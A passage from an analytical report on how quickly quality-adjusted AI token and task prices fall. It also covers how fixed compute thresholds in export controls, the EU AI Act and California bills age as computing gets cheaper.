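By then the laboratory's $1 billion buys 100 times as much effective compute as it did at the start, so its advantage over the startup is still 100 to 1. If the laboratory has also raised its spending by 3.5× a year, the advantage is about 4,700 to 1. Old capabilities can therefore spread to many developers while the gap in effective compute between the largest and smallest developers grows.

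Higher chip prices slow the access effect. If performance per dollar stops improving and only the algorithms get better, the startup needs 4.2 years instead of 3.1. This example assumes both companies use the same methods. The startup is delayed further if a laboratory keeps its best methods secret. When a laboratory publishes a model's weights, others can use the capability without paying to train it.

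A larger advantage in effective compute doesn't always give a larger advantage in practice. Pilz and colleagues point out that programs for recognising handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader has little left to gain and smaller developers can catch up. In trading or law, where AI models may compete directly, even a small lead could be very valuable. The curves in their paper are conceptual and don't measure how quickly any of this happens.

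### How a hedonic index works

Most companies that use AI pay for tokens rather than train models. A matched-model index misses the saving when a customer switches to a better product, whether that product is an AI model or a chip. A hedonic index includes that saving by using regression to estimate how price varies with quality, then tracking the price of a fixed level of quality.

Suppose that in January, model A has a capability score of 1 and costs $1 per million tokens, and model B has a score of 2 and costs $2. Each extra point doubles the price, so we would expect a model with a score of 3 to cost $4. In July, model C is released with a score of 3 and costs $1, while the prices of A and B are unchanged.

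A matched-model index records no change, because neither A nor B has become cheaper. The cheapest way to get a score of at least 2 has halved in price, from $2 to $1. In a simple hedonic calculation, A and B cost what the January pattern predicts and C costs a quarter of it. The average ratio (a geometric mean, which suits proportional changes) is

(1 × 1 × 0.25)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

If the January relationship between price and quality is held fixed, the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 37%. A regression on both months together would show a fall of only 17%, because the best model is now also one of the cheapest, which weakens the estimated relationship. The result therefore depends heavily on the estimated price of a point of quality.

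Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, applies the regression method to text and code models that developers can use through an API, a connection between a customer's software and the model:

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect

The coefficient β measures how much more customers pay for greater capability, and the month effects track the price of a constant level of capability. Zhu repeats the regression over rolling 13-month periods to let β vary over time, then links the latest monthly price change from each period.

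The data cover 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly recovered from archived web pages. Each price is for a mix of three input tokens to one output token. A separate set of 4,605 benchmark scores gives capability estimates for 782 models, 500 of which also have usable prices.

No benchmark covers every model, so Zhu borrows a method from educational testing that puts results from different exams on one scale:

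log(score / (1 − score)) = discrimination × (capability − difficulty) + error

Difficulty measures how hard each benchmark is, and discrimination measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Both older and newer models have been tested on ten "anchor" benchmarks, which makes it possible to compare the generations.

### What the index found

From January 2025 to July 2026, quality-adjusted prices fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or 0.51 a year in natural logarithms (0.11 to 0.89). The matched-model rate was 7% a year, or 0.07 in logarithms.

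The regression also separates listed prices from capability:

−0.51 = +0.07 (average listed price) − 0.58 (value of higher capability)

The average listed price of the models on sale rose. A customer who kept using the same model saved little, and most of the benefit came from moving to newer ones. A close precedent is a US price index for microprocessors, which, according to Zhu, understated quality-adjusted price declines once manufacturers stopped cutting the prices of older chips.

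If a company doubles its spending on tokens in a year, the matched-model index implies that it bought 2 / 0.93 ≈ 2.2 times as much quality-adjusted service, while the hedonic index implies 2 / 0.60 ≈ 3.3 times as much. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models without hedonic adjustment for software in the consumer price index, so official figures could miss much of such growth.

The fall was also uneven, with half of it coming in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano did. From January to July 2026 the index rose by 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28, so there is no evidence of a fall in those months. Rents on several AI chips were rising for much of this time, which may have discouraged price cuts, but Zhu doesn't test that explanation. With only seven months of data, a lack of cheap new models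 could explain the pause just as well.

Small changes to the period shift the estimate because so much changes within a few months. Starting in February 2025 instead of January lowers the annual rate from 0.51 to 0.43. Adding August 2026 raises it to 0.73, the result in the paper's first version. But August was the only month for which Zhu took prices from live web pages instead of archives, and the live pages listed different models. Among 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero. The apparent fall came from the change of source, so the November version ends in July.

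The index counts all listings equally, even those that few customers use. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, a simpler version of the index falls by a factor of about 7 a year without weights and about 22 when weighted by tokens (1.94 and 3.07 in natural logs). These rates come from one marketplace whose customers can switch models easily, so they don't describe the whole market. They do suggest prices may have fallen faster for active buyers than the main index implies. Posted prices also leave out bulk discounts, which may have grown or shrunk.

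Listed prices without a capability measure are even harder to interpret. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, with almost no trend for flagships. But Du sorts models into tiers partly by price, so a flagship that becomes much cheaper can leave its tier, which makes flagship prices look stable. The paper also classes GPT-4 as a flagship but uses its $30 launch price to start an example of the mid-range trend. These halving times are therefore weak evidence of how fast the price of any fixed level of capability falls.

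### Following the cheapest model at a fixed score

Most other studies choose a benchmark score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. In an early study of this kind, the venture capital firm a16z used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects, and estimated that prices fell about 10× a year. The firm warned that developers could have trained models on the questions.

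The range of 9× to 900× a year comes from Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, who extended the method to six benchmarks. Their price data show how much the periods covered by those rates differ. GPQA Diamond, in the table, is a set of PhD-level science questions.

| Level of performance | First price per million tokens | Last price | Total fall | Fitted annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU | $2.00, March 2023 | $0.07, October 2024 | 29× in 19 months | 9× |
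| GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond | $37.50, March 2023 | $0.12, December 2024 | 313× in 21 months | 40× |
| GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond | $7.50, May 2024 | $0.12, December 2024 | 63× in 7 months | About 900× |

The highest rate in the table, 900× a year, is an annual rate that Epoch AI calculated by fitting a line to prices that fell 63-fold in seven months. The prices in that series come from only four models. The 40× rate for GPT-4's level also comes from a fitted line, which starts at $53 and ends at $0.08. Using the actual first and last prices gives about 27× a year. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest falls are recent and may not last.

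The estimated price of matching GPT-4's original performance fell at different rates on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's fitted prices imply that it fell by a factor of about 16 a year on MMLU, 40 on GPQA Diamond and 77 on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between pairs of answers. "GPT-4-level" performance therefore has no single price, because a model that matches GPT-4 on one test may not match it on another.

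In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5–10× a year, while the cost of running benchmarks on frontier models rose 3–18×. Both can be true because better models are often larger and write more tokens per answer. The abstract for a workshop version called the price trend uncertain for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. This uncertainty is important because that benchmark is closer to paid work than a science quiz is.

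Emberson and Roodman (2026), in Epoch AI's *The Plunging Price of Thought*, measured the cost of completing a task instead of the cost per token. They found that it fell about 47% a quarter, or 13× a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, OpenAI's o3 reached 81.25% on GPQA Diamond at about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same level for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. That is at least 80× a year, much faster than the average across the five benchmarks.

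The data behind the 13× rate start in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes a price drop by a factor of hundreds of thousands in five years, but the part before 2023 is extrapolated from the later trend and outside research. A 13× annual drop compounds to about 371,000× over five years, so the five-year figure adds little independent evidence.

### Why the rates differ

The gap is easier to see when every result is in the same annual units. Gains multiply over time, so the natural logarithms in the last column compare speed more fairly than the factors do.

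| Study and measure | Period | Annual fall | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07× | 0.07 |
| Zhu, hedonic index | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7× | 0.51 |
| Zhu, cheapest model above a fixed capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.6× or 2.3× | 0.46 or 0.84 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, fixed score | Up to 2025 | 5–10× | 1.6–2.3 |
| Emberson and Roodman, fixed score per task | 2023 to 2026 | 13× | 2.6 |
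| Epoch AI, fixed score per token | Up to early 2025 | 9–900× | 2.2–6.8 |

The hedonic index averages over many models while the other studies follow only the cheapest, but this difference can't explain most of the gap with Emberson and Roodman. When Zhu follows the cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025, the price falls by 0.46 a year, slightly more slowly than the hedonic index. With the cut-off at the 75th percentile, it falls by 0.84 a year, still far below Emberson and Roodman's 2.6.

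Part of the difference comes from the periods covered. Epoch AI's token data end just after Zhu's begin, so they include the large price falls of 2023 and 2024 but not the flat months of 2026. The averaging method also matters, even within the earlier period. An OECD index, which adjusts for quality across several kinds of AI model, fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025. Zhu calculates this as a fall of 0.88 a year in logs, or 2.4× a year. That is much slower than even Epoch AI's slowest rate for roughly the same years, although the OECD index covers more than text.

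How recently a level of performance was new also makes a difference. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a newly reached level fell by 66% a quarter at first, slowing to 32% two years later. At a constant pace, those rates would be:

New capability: 1 / 0.34^4 ≈ 75× a year

Two-year-old capability: 1 / 0.68^4 ≈ 4.7× a year

A study that tracks recently reached scores will usually find faster declines than one that tracks older scores. Declines were also faster for mathematics, at 50–52% a quarter, than for games, at 39–43%. No single annual rate applies to all capabilities, or to one capability over time.

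Part of the early fall may come from lower profit margins. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a new level of capability can charge extra until competitors catch up, though they don't test this. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* gives some support by showing that prices for open-licence models, which any company can host, fell more slowly and evenly than prices for all models. Competition among hosts probably keeps those prices closer to cost. The Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes that the price of a capability and the cost of producing it don't necessarily fall at the same rate.

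Token use can make the price per task move very differently from the price per token:

cost per task = price per token × tokens used

If a new model costs a tenth as much per token and needs a fifth as many tokens, the cost per task falls by a factor of 50, while an index of token prices falls only by a factor of 10. The cost per task sometimes rises even as token prices fall. If the token price halves but a reasoning model writes eight times as many tokens, each task costs four times as much. Buyers can avoid some of that increase by choosing the model and reasoning setting for each task, but most companies don't switch that often.

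Zhu tried to build a hedonic price index per task but couldn't establish that prices fell. One version rose by 0.31 a year, another rose by 0.79 and a third fell by 0.48, all with intervals that included zero. The main problem was that Zhu applied token counts from a single measurement in July or August 2026 to earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's frontier of cheapest options. Zhu's result therefore neither confirms nor contradicts their 13× rate.

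The cost of running frontier models can rise because users give them harder work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a person would need. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that running costs have risen because these tasks have become longer. It estimates that frontier models do tasks of this length for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't increased as the models improved.

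If running the model costs 3% as much as human work and a person costs $100 an hour, a one-hour task costs $3 to run and an eight-hour task costs $24. But the model fails half of these tasks. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, each success costs 6% of the human price, and someone still has to find the failures. The 3% figure is therefore a good measure of running cost but understates the full cost of replacing a worker.

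The price per task at a fixed score is the best guide to what today's capability will cost next year, preferably using a rate of price change for capabilities of the same age. A hedonic index is better for deflating total spending, ideally weighted by how much customers use each model. Neither measure predicts the bill of a company that always moves to the newest model and gives it longer tasks.

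### Why the same ranking can give different rates

A hedonic index depends on the distances between models on the capability scale, not only on their order. In the earlier example, models A and B have scores of 1 and 2 and prices of $1 and $2. A new model C costs $2. If C scores 3, the January pattern predicts a price of $4, so C is 50% cheaper than expected. If a different scale gives C a score of 2.1, the predicted price is about $2.14 and C is only 7% cheaper. The models rank in the same order on both scales, but the estimated gain to buyers is much larger on the first.

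Zhu tested this with the ten anchor benchmarks. On six of the nine that the test could cover, models released in different years scored differently even after allowing for overall capability. Training newer models on the benchmark questions could cause this, but so could other differences between models from different years. Zhu then rebuilt the scale without those six benchmarks and compared the results under three ways of handling error in the capability estimates.

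| Treatment of error | Annual log fall, all ten anchors | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from each model's plausible range | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Uncertain estimates moved towards the average | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Best estimates taken as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 |

The rankings barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two scales, but the estimated fall shrank by more than half in the last two rows. Random noise in the new scale is an unlikely cause, because enough noise to do that should also have mixed up the rankings. Instead, the new scale changed the distances between models, which roughly halved the estimated price of extra capability.

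The reasoning behind Zhu's warning is therefore sound, but the size of the effect is less certain. For the first treatment, which Zhu chose before seeing the results, the drop of 0.17 has an interval from −0.32 to +0.67. That treatment also tends to understate the link between price and capability, so 0.51 may be too low if all ten anchors are reliable. The data are not enough to determine which treatment is right. Across the six combinations, prices fall by 29% to 59% a year, compared with 7% for matched models, although two of the six intervals include no fall.

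The warning applies less directly to studies of the cheapest model at a fixed score. They use scores only to identify which models reach the threshold, so stretching the scale doesn't change their results. But one cheap model trained too closely on the test can determine the price they report. Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, sets the last price in both GPQA rows of the earlier table. If a model in that position had learned to do well on GPQA without becoming equally good at other scientific work, the price of useful capability would have fallen less than the series implies.

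Claims about the speed of AI progress also depend on the distances between models' scores, not just their order. Zhu's scale and the Epoch Capabilities Index have a rank correlation of 0.93 across 504 models, which is good evidence that both put models in roughly the right order. The correlation doesn't confirm that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year, or that a 14-point gain means the same at the top of the scale as lower down. Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model in November 2026 to improve its uncertainty estimates, but the distances still depend on which benchmarks the index includes. Anyone quoting a rate from such a scale should recalculate it without the most doubtful benchmarks and publish both results.

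## What happens to fixed compute thresholds in law

A legal threshold stays the same until someone changes it, while prices, chips and training methods keep changing. The United States had this problem long before it had any AI rules. In the 1990s it required export licences for computers above a set speed. It raised the limit repeatedly, and in 2006 it stopped using the unit the limit was measured in.

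### The export limits on computers

The old limits were in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers, with stricter rules for those it trusted less. The most disputed limits were for tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel.

| Announced | Limit for tier 3 | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military users, 7,000 for civilian ones | A Stanford University study concluded that such computers were uncontrollable |
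| In force before August 2000 | 12,500 and 20,000 MTOPS | Rapid technological change |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all users | Rapid technological change |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Better technology, mass-market sales and foreign availability |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | A forecast that servers of this speed would soon be widely available |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new unit | MTOPS didn't separate ordinary computers from specialised ones |

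In *Export Controls* (2002), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that presidents revised the limits seven times from 1993 to January 2002 and raised them nearly a thousandfold. That is about 2.4× a year over eight years. At 5× a year, the compute used in the largest AI training runs would grow by the same factor in a little over four years.

Most of the official reasons concerned what buyers could get elsewhere. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) justified the August 2000 limits by citing continuing technological advances in the computer industry. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) said a limit should be just above the speed that risky buyers could already get from outside the United States.

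A limit chosen this way depends on the market rather than on the danger. Defense Department officials told GAO that the 190,000 MTOPS figure was based on the market and the administration's view of what it could control, not on military uses. A 2001 report from the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency had concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers, but within about a year the limit was 19 times that speed.

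GAO also found that the market forecast behind the 2002 increase was wrong. The president's report to Congress named ten companies that would sell 32-processor servers of about 190,000 MTOPS early that year. By May, only one of them, Unisys, was making such a server. The forecast had come from the computer industry, and the Commerce Department hadn't done its own study of foreign availability. GAO had made a similar complaint about the 1996 increase in *Export Controls* (1998), which found that the Stanford study lacked evidence for its conclusion.

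The administration had a better argument in clustering, which means linking many ordinary computers so that they work as one. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that by 2000 people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from parts that needed no licence, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000 MTOPS. GAO itself concluded that the controls were ineffective, so its later criticism was less about abandoning the old limit than about repeatedly changing it without the analysis the law required. Since 1998, the president had had to tell Congress what each increase would mean for foreign availability, military uses and national security.

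Congress had also written MTOPS into law, and the Commerce Department told GAO in 2002 that replacing it would require changing the statute. International coordination was slow too. The United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS while the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, stayed at 28,000. They agreed to the higher figure in December 2002, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced the matching change to the US control list a year later.

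The new unit in 2006 was Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). It counts only 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulation needs, and gives more weight to vector processors, the specialised designs in many supercomputers of the time:

APP = 0.9 × 64-bit speed of vector processors + 0.3 × 64-bit speed of other processors

With speeds in trillions of operations per second, the limit of 0.75 allowed an ordinary machine 2.5 and a vector machine about 0.83. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives the reasons for the change. MTOPS had included operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had begun to do very quickly for sound and video. Counting them could overstate a computer's scientific ability by up to a factor of two.

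Some old limits had no agreed equivalent in the new unit, so officials had to convert them. They looked for a chip whose MTOPS rating matched the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. A limit of 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386 from the 1980s, became 0.00001 weighted teraflops. They also found that one provision on licence reviews still used 500 MTOPS, because officials had overlooked it each time they raised the main limit.

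A decade after the change of unit, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised the APP limit again. A single H100 does about 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second on its general-purpose circuits, so with the 0.3 weight it would score about 10, roughly 14 times the 2006 limit.

Today's limits on AI chips use Total Processing Performance (TPP), which instead counts the fast short-number arithmetic that AI relies on. The main limit in the US rules of October 2023 was a TPP of 4,800. An H100 scores about 15,800 and an H20 about 2,400. A second test divides TPP by the area of the chip, partly so that designers can't avoid the limit by selling the same computing power as several smaller chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider exports to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000, subject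 to a limit on memory bandwidth. This figure is more than four times the 2023 limit. The change affected who could get a licence, but the same chips still needed one.

### Triggers and update clauses in AI law

Export limits apply to a machine's speed, while AI laws mostly use the total number of operations used to train a model. Under Article 51 of the European Union's *AI Act*, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate and secure the model, reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

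In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models above a general threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. No released model in Epoch AI's data had crossed that threshold by then, and the first to do so, Grok-3, came out the following month. Regulation then moved to the states, with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

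| Measure | Compute trigger | How the number can change |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | The Commission amends it by delegated act |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The Secretary of Commerce was to update it regularly |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The legislature amends it, with yearly advice from a state agency from 2027 |
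| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | More than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | A state agency would have set the compute figure from 2027 |

A delegated act changes details of an EU law without new legislation. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt such acts "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The Commission therefore has a duty to update the number, but it judges when an update is necessary and has no deadline.

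*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends that US officials review the threshold at least every couple of months. If frontier training compute grows 5× a year, it grows about 1.3× between two-monthly reviews and 5× between California's yearly ones. A review doesn't have to change the threshold, though, and developers need some notice of the rules that will apply to a training run they are planning.

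California's SB 53 reserves most of its duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a $100 million compute-cost test, but the governor's amendments replaced this with a revenue test, bringing the law closer to California's. Chip prices don't directly affect a revenue test, but the test leaves out a small company with a very large model, at least until the company earns enough revenue to pass the threshold.

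The laws also differ in what they count. The EU's total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, and SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler preferred to count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to a model's compute and never much more than 14% in the large models they knew of. That choice was reasonable in 2024 but is a poor one now that developers use far more reinforcement learning. A model with 8×10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 4×10^24 of reinforcement learning exceeds the EU threshold only if both count.

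The type of operation a law counts could also matter. The US order and SB 53 cover "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU Act mentions only floating-point ones. Many developers already run finished models using integer (whole-number) arithmetic. If they also trained models this way, they could do a large amount of computation that the EU presumption didn't count. Heim and Koessler advised the EU to use the broader term for this reason.

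### What it costs to cross

An H100 at 40% utilisation takes about 7 million hours to do 10^25 FLOP. The table shows the cost of those hours at three rental rates from the past year or so.

| Price per H100-hour | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Compute for $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | $12 million | $119 million | 8.4×10^25 FLOP |
| $2.74 (completed rentals, October 2026) | $19 million | $192 million | 5.2×10^25 FLOP |
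| $3.53 (advertised, October 2026) | $25 million | $248 million | 4.0×10^25 FLOP |

At 2026 prices, companies well behind the leaders can afford a training run that reaches the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but reaching the American threshold of 10^26 still requires the budget of a much larger laboratory. MiniMax, for example, spent about $32 million on final training runs over twelve months. That would pay for one run of 10^25 FLOP at $2.74 an hour, but a run of 10^26 would cost more than the company's entire R&D compute budget of $141 million.

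Heim and Koessler's estimates are lower, at $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. They assumed a rental price of $1.80 an hour, which they called optimistic. To match their totals, the chips would also have to run at about 72% of their 16-bit peak, above the 48% that BLOOM's developers reported. At $1.80 an hour and 40% utilisation, the two runs would cost about $13 million and $126 million.

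This difference would have mattered under SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have made their own reasonable assessment of the cost, using "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". At any price in the table, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs more than $100 million, so the cost test would not have exempted any run above the compute threshold. At Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP, it would have exempted runs between 10^26 and about 1.4×10^26 FLOP.

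The number format can also affect whether the bill covers a run. Suppose a developer trains in 8-bit arithmetic and reaches 30% of the H100's 8-bit peak. Each chip then does about 2.1×10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes 47 million chip-hours. At $1.70 an hour, the run costs about $80 million, which is below the cost test. At $2.74 an hour, it costs $128 million, which is above the test. Whether the bill covered a run could therefore have depended on rental prices in the month the run began.

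A law that used only a dollar test would depend even more on prices. At 40% utilisation and the one-year contract rate, a run of 7×10^25 FLOP would have cost about $84 million in October 2025 and $116 million in March 2026. A $100 million threshold would have covered the run in March but not in October, although the amount of computation and the kind of chip were the same.

SB 1047 didn't say whether an average market price meant the price of completed rentals or advertised ones, which differed by 29% in October 2026. It also didn't say how to average the prices of a cheap older chip and an expensive new one. A developer near the threshold would have had an obvious reason to choose the lower price, and regulators would have had to decide whether that choice was reasonable.

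The bill would have raised the $100 million limit each year in line with California's consumer prices, which have little to do with the price of computing. The dollar test would have become looser when computing got cheaper and stricter during a shortage. If consumer prices rose 3% and compute per dollar improved 49%, the training compute a developer could buy without exceeding the limit would grow by about 53% in a year. If the price of renting compute rose by a third instead, that amount would shrink by nearly a quarter.

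### How many models have crossed

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Estimates put a few others above that threshold, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models worldwide.

Published figures for the 10^26 FLOP threshold are mostly projections after Grok-3. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median of 10 models above the threshold by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. The 2027 median falls to about 10 if investment levels off and rises to about 80 if it booms.

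These projections cover only "notable" models, which are highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or otherwise important. Epoch AI also counts each large training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are one entry because the developer made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that treats every released variant as a separate model would count more models. The data also leave out models with no public compute estimate, and in 2023 only 44 of 70 notable models had one.

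The projections now look somewhat high. They assume that the largest run grows 4.6× a year, but in September 2026 the largest known run was still Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Growth at that rate would have produced a run of about 3×10^27 FLOP by then. Undisclosed runs may explain some of the gap. The European Commission should have a better count than outsiders of models on the EU market, since developers have to notify it.

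Models well below the frontier are more numerous and harder to track. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 were notable. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 as one sign that a model is general-purpose, so this low fixed threshold already covers hundreds of models.

### Whether cheaper hardware changes the risk

Heim and Koessler argue that cheaper hardware changes who crosses a compute threshold but not what a model trained with that much compute can do. Training compute is useful to regulators because more of it tends to make a model better at predicting its data. Better prediction tends to bring greater capabilities, which tend to bring greater risk. None of these connections depends on the price of a chip-hour. They accept that each connection is loose, and they call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

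They therefore object to part of Article 51(3), which lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons to update the threshold. They think this reason may reflect a misunderstanding if it refers to cheaper computing. A regulator might still raise the threshold when computing gets cheaper, to reduce the burden on small companies and its own staff, but it would be accepting more risk.

The argument is hard to dispute for a single training run. Contract prices for renting H100s rose by more than a third between October 2025 and March 2026, but the same code and data on the same chips would have produced an equally capable model in either month.

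New hardware can also change how capable a model a given number of operations produces. If a developer does more of its operations in short number formats, 10^25 of them may yield a slightly weaker model. This effect is probably small, because developers avoid formats that noticeably harm the result. Where it exists, it is a reason to raise the threshold regardless of cost.

Cheaper computing also affects what happens before and after the final training run. A developer that pays less per chip-hour can test more ideas before the run, which may make the final model better at the same FLOP count. Heim and Koessler would class this as algorithmic progress, which they do want regulators to consider, but it results partly from falling hardware costs. After training, cheaper chips let a user with a given budget run more copies of a model or give it more time on each problem. A model trained with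 10^25 FLOP can then do more for that user, even though its weights are the same.

Total risk also depends on the number of developers. Suppose each model above a threshold has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one accident that year is about 4% with four such models and about 26% with thirty. The 1% is invented, but the example shows that total risk can rise a great deal even when each model is as risky as before. Heim and Koessler's claim is about the risk from each model, so it doesn't imply that regulators can ignore the spread of cheap computing.

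Algorithmic efficiency is harder to deal with because it gives reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. If methods improve 3× a year, a regulator that wanted to keep covering the capability of a 10^25 FLOP run from 2023 would have to lower the threshold to 3.7×10^23 FLOP by 2026. At 40% utilisation and $2.74 per chip-hour, a run of that size costs about $700,000, which many startups and some universities could afford. The lower threshold would place duties on many small developers, which is a reason to raise it.

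Heim and Koessler also think the efficiency rate sets only an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall. If defences improve, or experience shows that models of a certain size are fairly harmless, the threshold could fall more slowly, stay where it is or rise. They point out that Article 51(3) mentions neither possibility.

### The dispute over the EU's number

The Commission has considered changing the compute threshold. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note, first seen by the news service MLex, that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, the Commission still hadn't committed to raising it. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that observers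 expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months.

The Act's wording supports their case because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean a group that changes over time, since legislators could have named a date to fix it. In 2024 they classed models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 operations as frontier models. The largest known run used about 5×10^26, so a model just above 10^25 now has about a fiftieth of the leader's training compute. The presumption now covers models that arguably fall outside the definition.

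There is also a good case for keeping the threshold fixed. It is only a first filter, and a developer can try to show that its model is harmless. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP today is also more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2023, so its distance from the frontier is a poor guide to whether it could do damage. If legislators were concerned about what a model can do, they have less reason to raise the threshold than the growth of the largest training runs suggests. Companies also benefit when the rule doesn't change between planning a training run and releasing the model.

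The strength of this case depends on how much work the duties involve. A notification takes little work, but evaluations, risk assessments and security could seriously burden a company that spent $19 million on a training run. The computer export limits are a warning for both sides, because officials left some numbers in place long after they had stopped making sense and raised others because of forecasts that proved wrong.

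The EU amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026, mainly to give companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk AI systems. The amendments took effect on 27 July and did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). The Commission's powers to enforce those duties were due to begin in August.

If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the cost of reaching it at $2.74 an hour would rise from $19 million to $192 million, and most of the 30 or so models in the June 2025 count would probably no longer meet the presumption. The Commission could still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk based on criteria such as its capabilities, training data and number of users, but it would have to rely on those criteria much more than it does now. The February note listed systemic-risk criteria among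 the items the Commission had given lower priority, so the Commission could raise the threshold before it has improved its means of identifying dangerous models below it.

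## Ways to reset a threshold as the frontier moves

Before changing a compute threshold, a regulator has to decide what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models has to rise as the largest training runs grow. One meant to identify the richest developers has to follow their revenue or spending instead of the size of any one run. One meant to mark a fixed level of danger has to fall as training methods improve, unless better defences make up for the difference.

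Heim and Koessler discuss how far from the frontier to set a threshold. A threshold above the largest existing runs covers few models, but those are the most likely to have capabilities nobody has seen before. A threshold at the level of the current leading models lets governments check companies' safety claims about them. A lower threshold leaves a margin of safety but creates work for developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

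Compute works least well as a measure of danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes compute thresholds from capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, and from risk thresholds, which are based on how much harm is likely. It supports using compute as a first filter, but not to decide whether a risk is acceptable. A regulator concerned with a fixed level of danger would therefore use compute to choose which models to test, then rely on the test results.

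### Rules that follow the frontier

The simplest rule raises the number at a set rate. EU lawmakers agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. If they had included an increase of 5× a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of growth in frontier training compute, the threshold after three years would be

10^25 × 5^3 = 1.25×10^27 FLOP

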